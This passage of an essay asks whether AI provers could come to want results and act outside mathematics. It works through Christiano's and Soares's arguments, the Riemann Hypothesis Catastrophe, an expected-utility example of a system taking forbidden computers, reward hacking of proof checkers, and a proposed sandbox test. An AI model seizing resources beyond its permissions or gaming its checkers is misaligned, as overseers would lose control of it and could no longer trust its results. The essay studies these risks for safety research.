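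People can run this test on a prover by asking it to prove a statement and then asking it to look for a counterexample. If it works equally persistently on both, its goal comes from the request, not from a preference for the statement being true, and people can change the goal by asking for something else. Christiano pointed out that arguments that AI is dangerous need a stronger kind of wanting, one that people cannot redirect or reliably test for. He agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but he thought the cause would be training by reward. A system that earns high reward in many different situations may come to want the reward itself, or something that usually goes with it.

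Soares argues that the two kinds are hard to separate on long tasks. Nobody can write out a full plan for a series of experiments, because each result changes what to do next and the plan would have to cover every possible result. Even in chess, no adviser could hand over a complete list of moves before the game. So anyone who wants the outcome needs the reasoner involved throughout.

His critics answered that people could consult the reasoner at every step. It would then give a series of good answers and might not be aiming at the final result. One critic imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews the AI's work an hour at a time and rates how promising it looks. The AI would learn to do things that look promising to the reviewer rather than to reach the final result by any available means.

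Mathematicians' experience suggests that rewarding an AI for hourly approval of its work would be an inefficient way to make discoveries. Reviewers would have given low marks to much of the year that Wiles spent failing to repair his proof, and apparent progress was a poor guide to success for Metcalfe and Wiebe's puzzle-solvers and Lehman and Stanley's robots. If hourly approval works badly for the same reasons, a developer who wants hard theorems will be tempted to reward finished proofs instead, and Christiano thought that rewarding results might lead an AI to want things.

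A later review of Soares's post suggests ways to avoid the problem without giving up long projects. For example, an AI could want a distant outcome and also want to act with integrity, and the second desire could win whenever they conflict. Mathematicians are an everyday example, since many have badly wanted to prove a theorem but hardly any have committed a crime such as burglary to do so.

### How a proof could become a reason to act on the world

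No system can make the Riemann hypothesis true, just as Aristotle's geometer could not change the properties of a square. A system can only cause events in the world, such as a proof being written to a file, a checker accepting it, or a person believing it. So a mathematical goal does not by itself confine a system to mathematics. Stockfish is confined to chess because it chooses only among legal chess moves.

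An old thought experiment shows what can happen without such a limit. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis, turns all the matter in the solar system into computing machinery, and exterminates humanity in the process. The idea may come from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a version of it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI in the story keeps its mathematical goal throughout, but it has more possible actions than Stockfish does.

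The expected-utility rule shows how this could happen on a smaller scale. Say that a proof is worth 1 to a system and failure is worth 0. With the computers it has, it would succeed with probability 0.6. With ten times as many, the probability would be 0.75, but there is a 5 per cent chance that trying to take them would end the project. Taking them then gives

0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125,

so the rule recommends it. If the system also counts breaking the rules as a loss of 0.2, the figure falls to 0.5125, and it should leave the computers alone.

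On a harder problem, the system might have a 0.1 chance of success with the computers it has and a 0.6 chance with more. Taking more then gives 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.37, and the same scruple no longer prevents it. A system's good behaviour on problems it can already solve may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on problems it can't. An absolute prohibition would still prevent the system from taking the computers, and so would a habit of never considering the option, as long as the habit lasted.

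The way proofs are judged could also give a system goals outside mathematics. A system that developers reward whenever a checker accepts its work may come to aim at acceptance itself, much as AlphaEvolve found loopholes in its scoring programs. Such a system would mostly look for bugs in a formal checker, but with a human judge it could learn what persuades people, and it would then have a goal that concerns them. Mathematicians who, like Tao, want AI to produce proofs that people can understand will have to bring back human judgement.

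Long projects add to the risk because they give a system time to meet obstacles outside mathematics, including people who want to stop it. In 2021 Ngo hoped this might be avoidable, imagining an AI that was excellent at analysing data for hours or days but lost track of its work after a week or a month because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky replied that one language model had been trained on passages of about 380 words or word-pieces and could then process about 4,000. Alpöge's timeline with Claude covers nearly six weeks, and Snider mentions 175,000 files of computer-checked proof. Alpöge must have provided some of the continuity, but limited memory no longer looks like much of a safeguard.

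The shortest route from doing mathematics to acting in the world requires no change in the system. Developers already train general-purpose models on text about all kinds of subjects, connect them to the internet and teach them to carry out practical tasks as well as proofs. A prover trained only on mathematics would at least start without the knowledge it needs to find a server or deceive its owner.

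Researchers could test whether a general-purpose model's mathematical goal is starting to drive its actions outside mathematics. They could give the model a series of hard problems in a sealed copy of a computer network, leave some forbidden processors within reach, and vary how much those processors would help. If the model used them more often when they were more useful, it would be weighing the rule against the benefit of finding a proof. If it never used them, even when they were the only way to succeed, it would be either treating the rule as fixed or failing to consider breaking it. Researchers could tell which by pointing the processors out.
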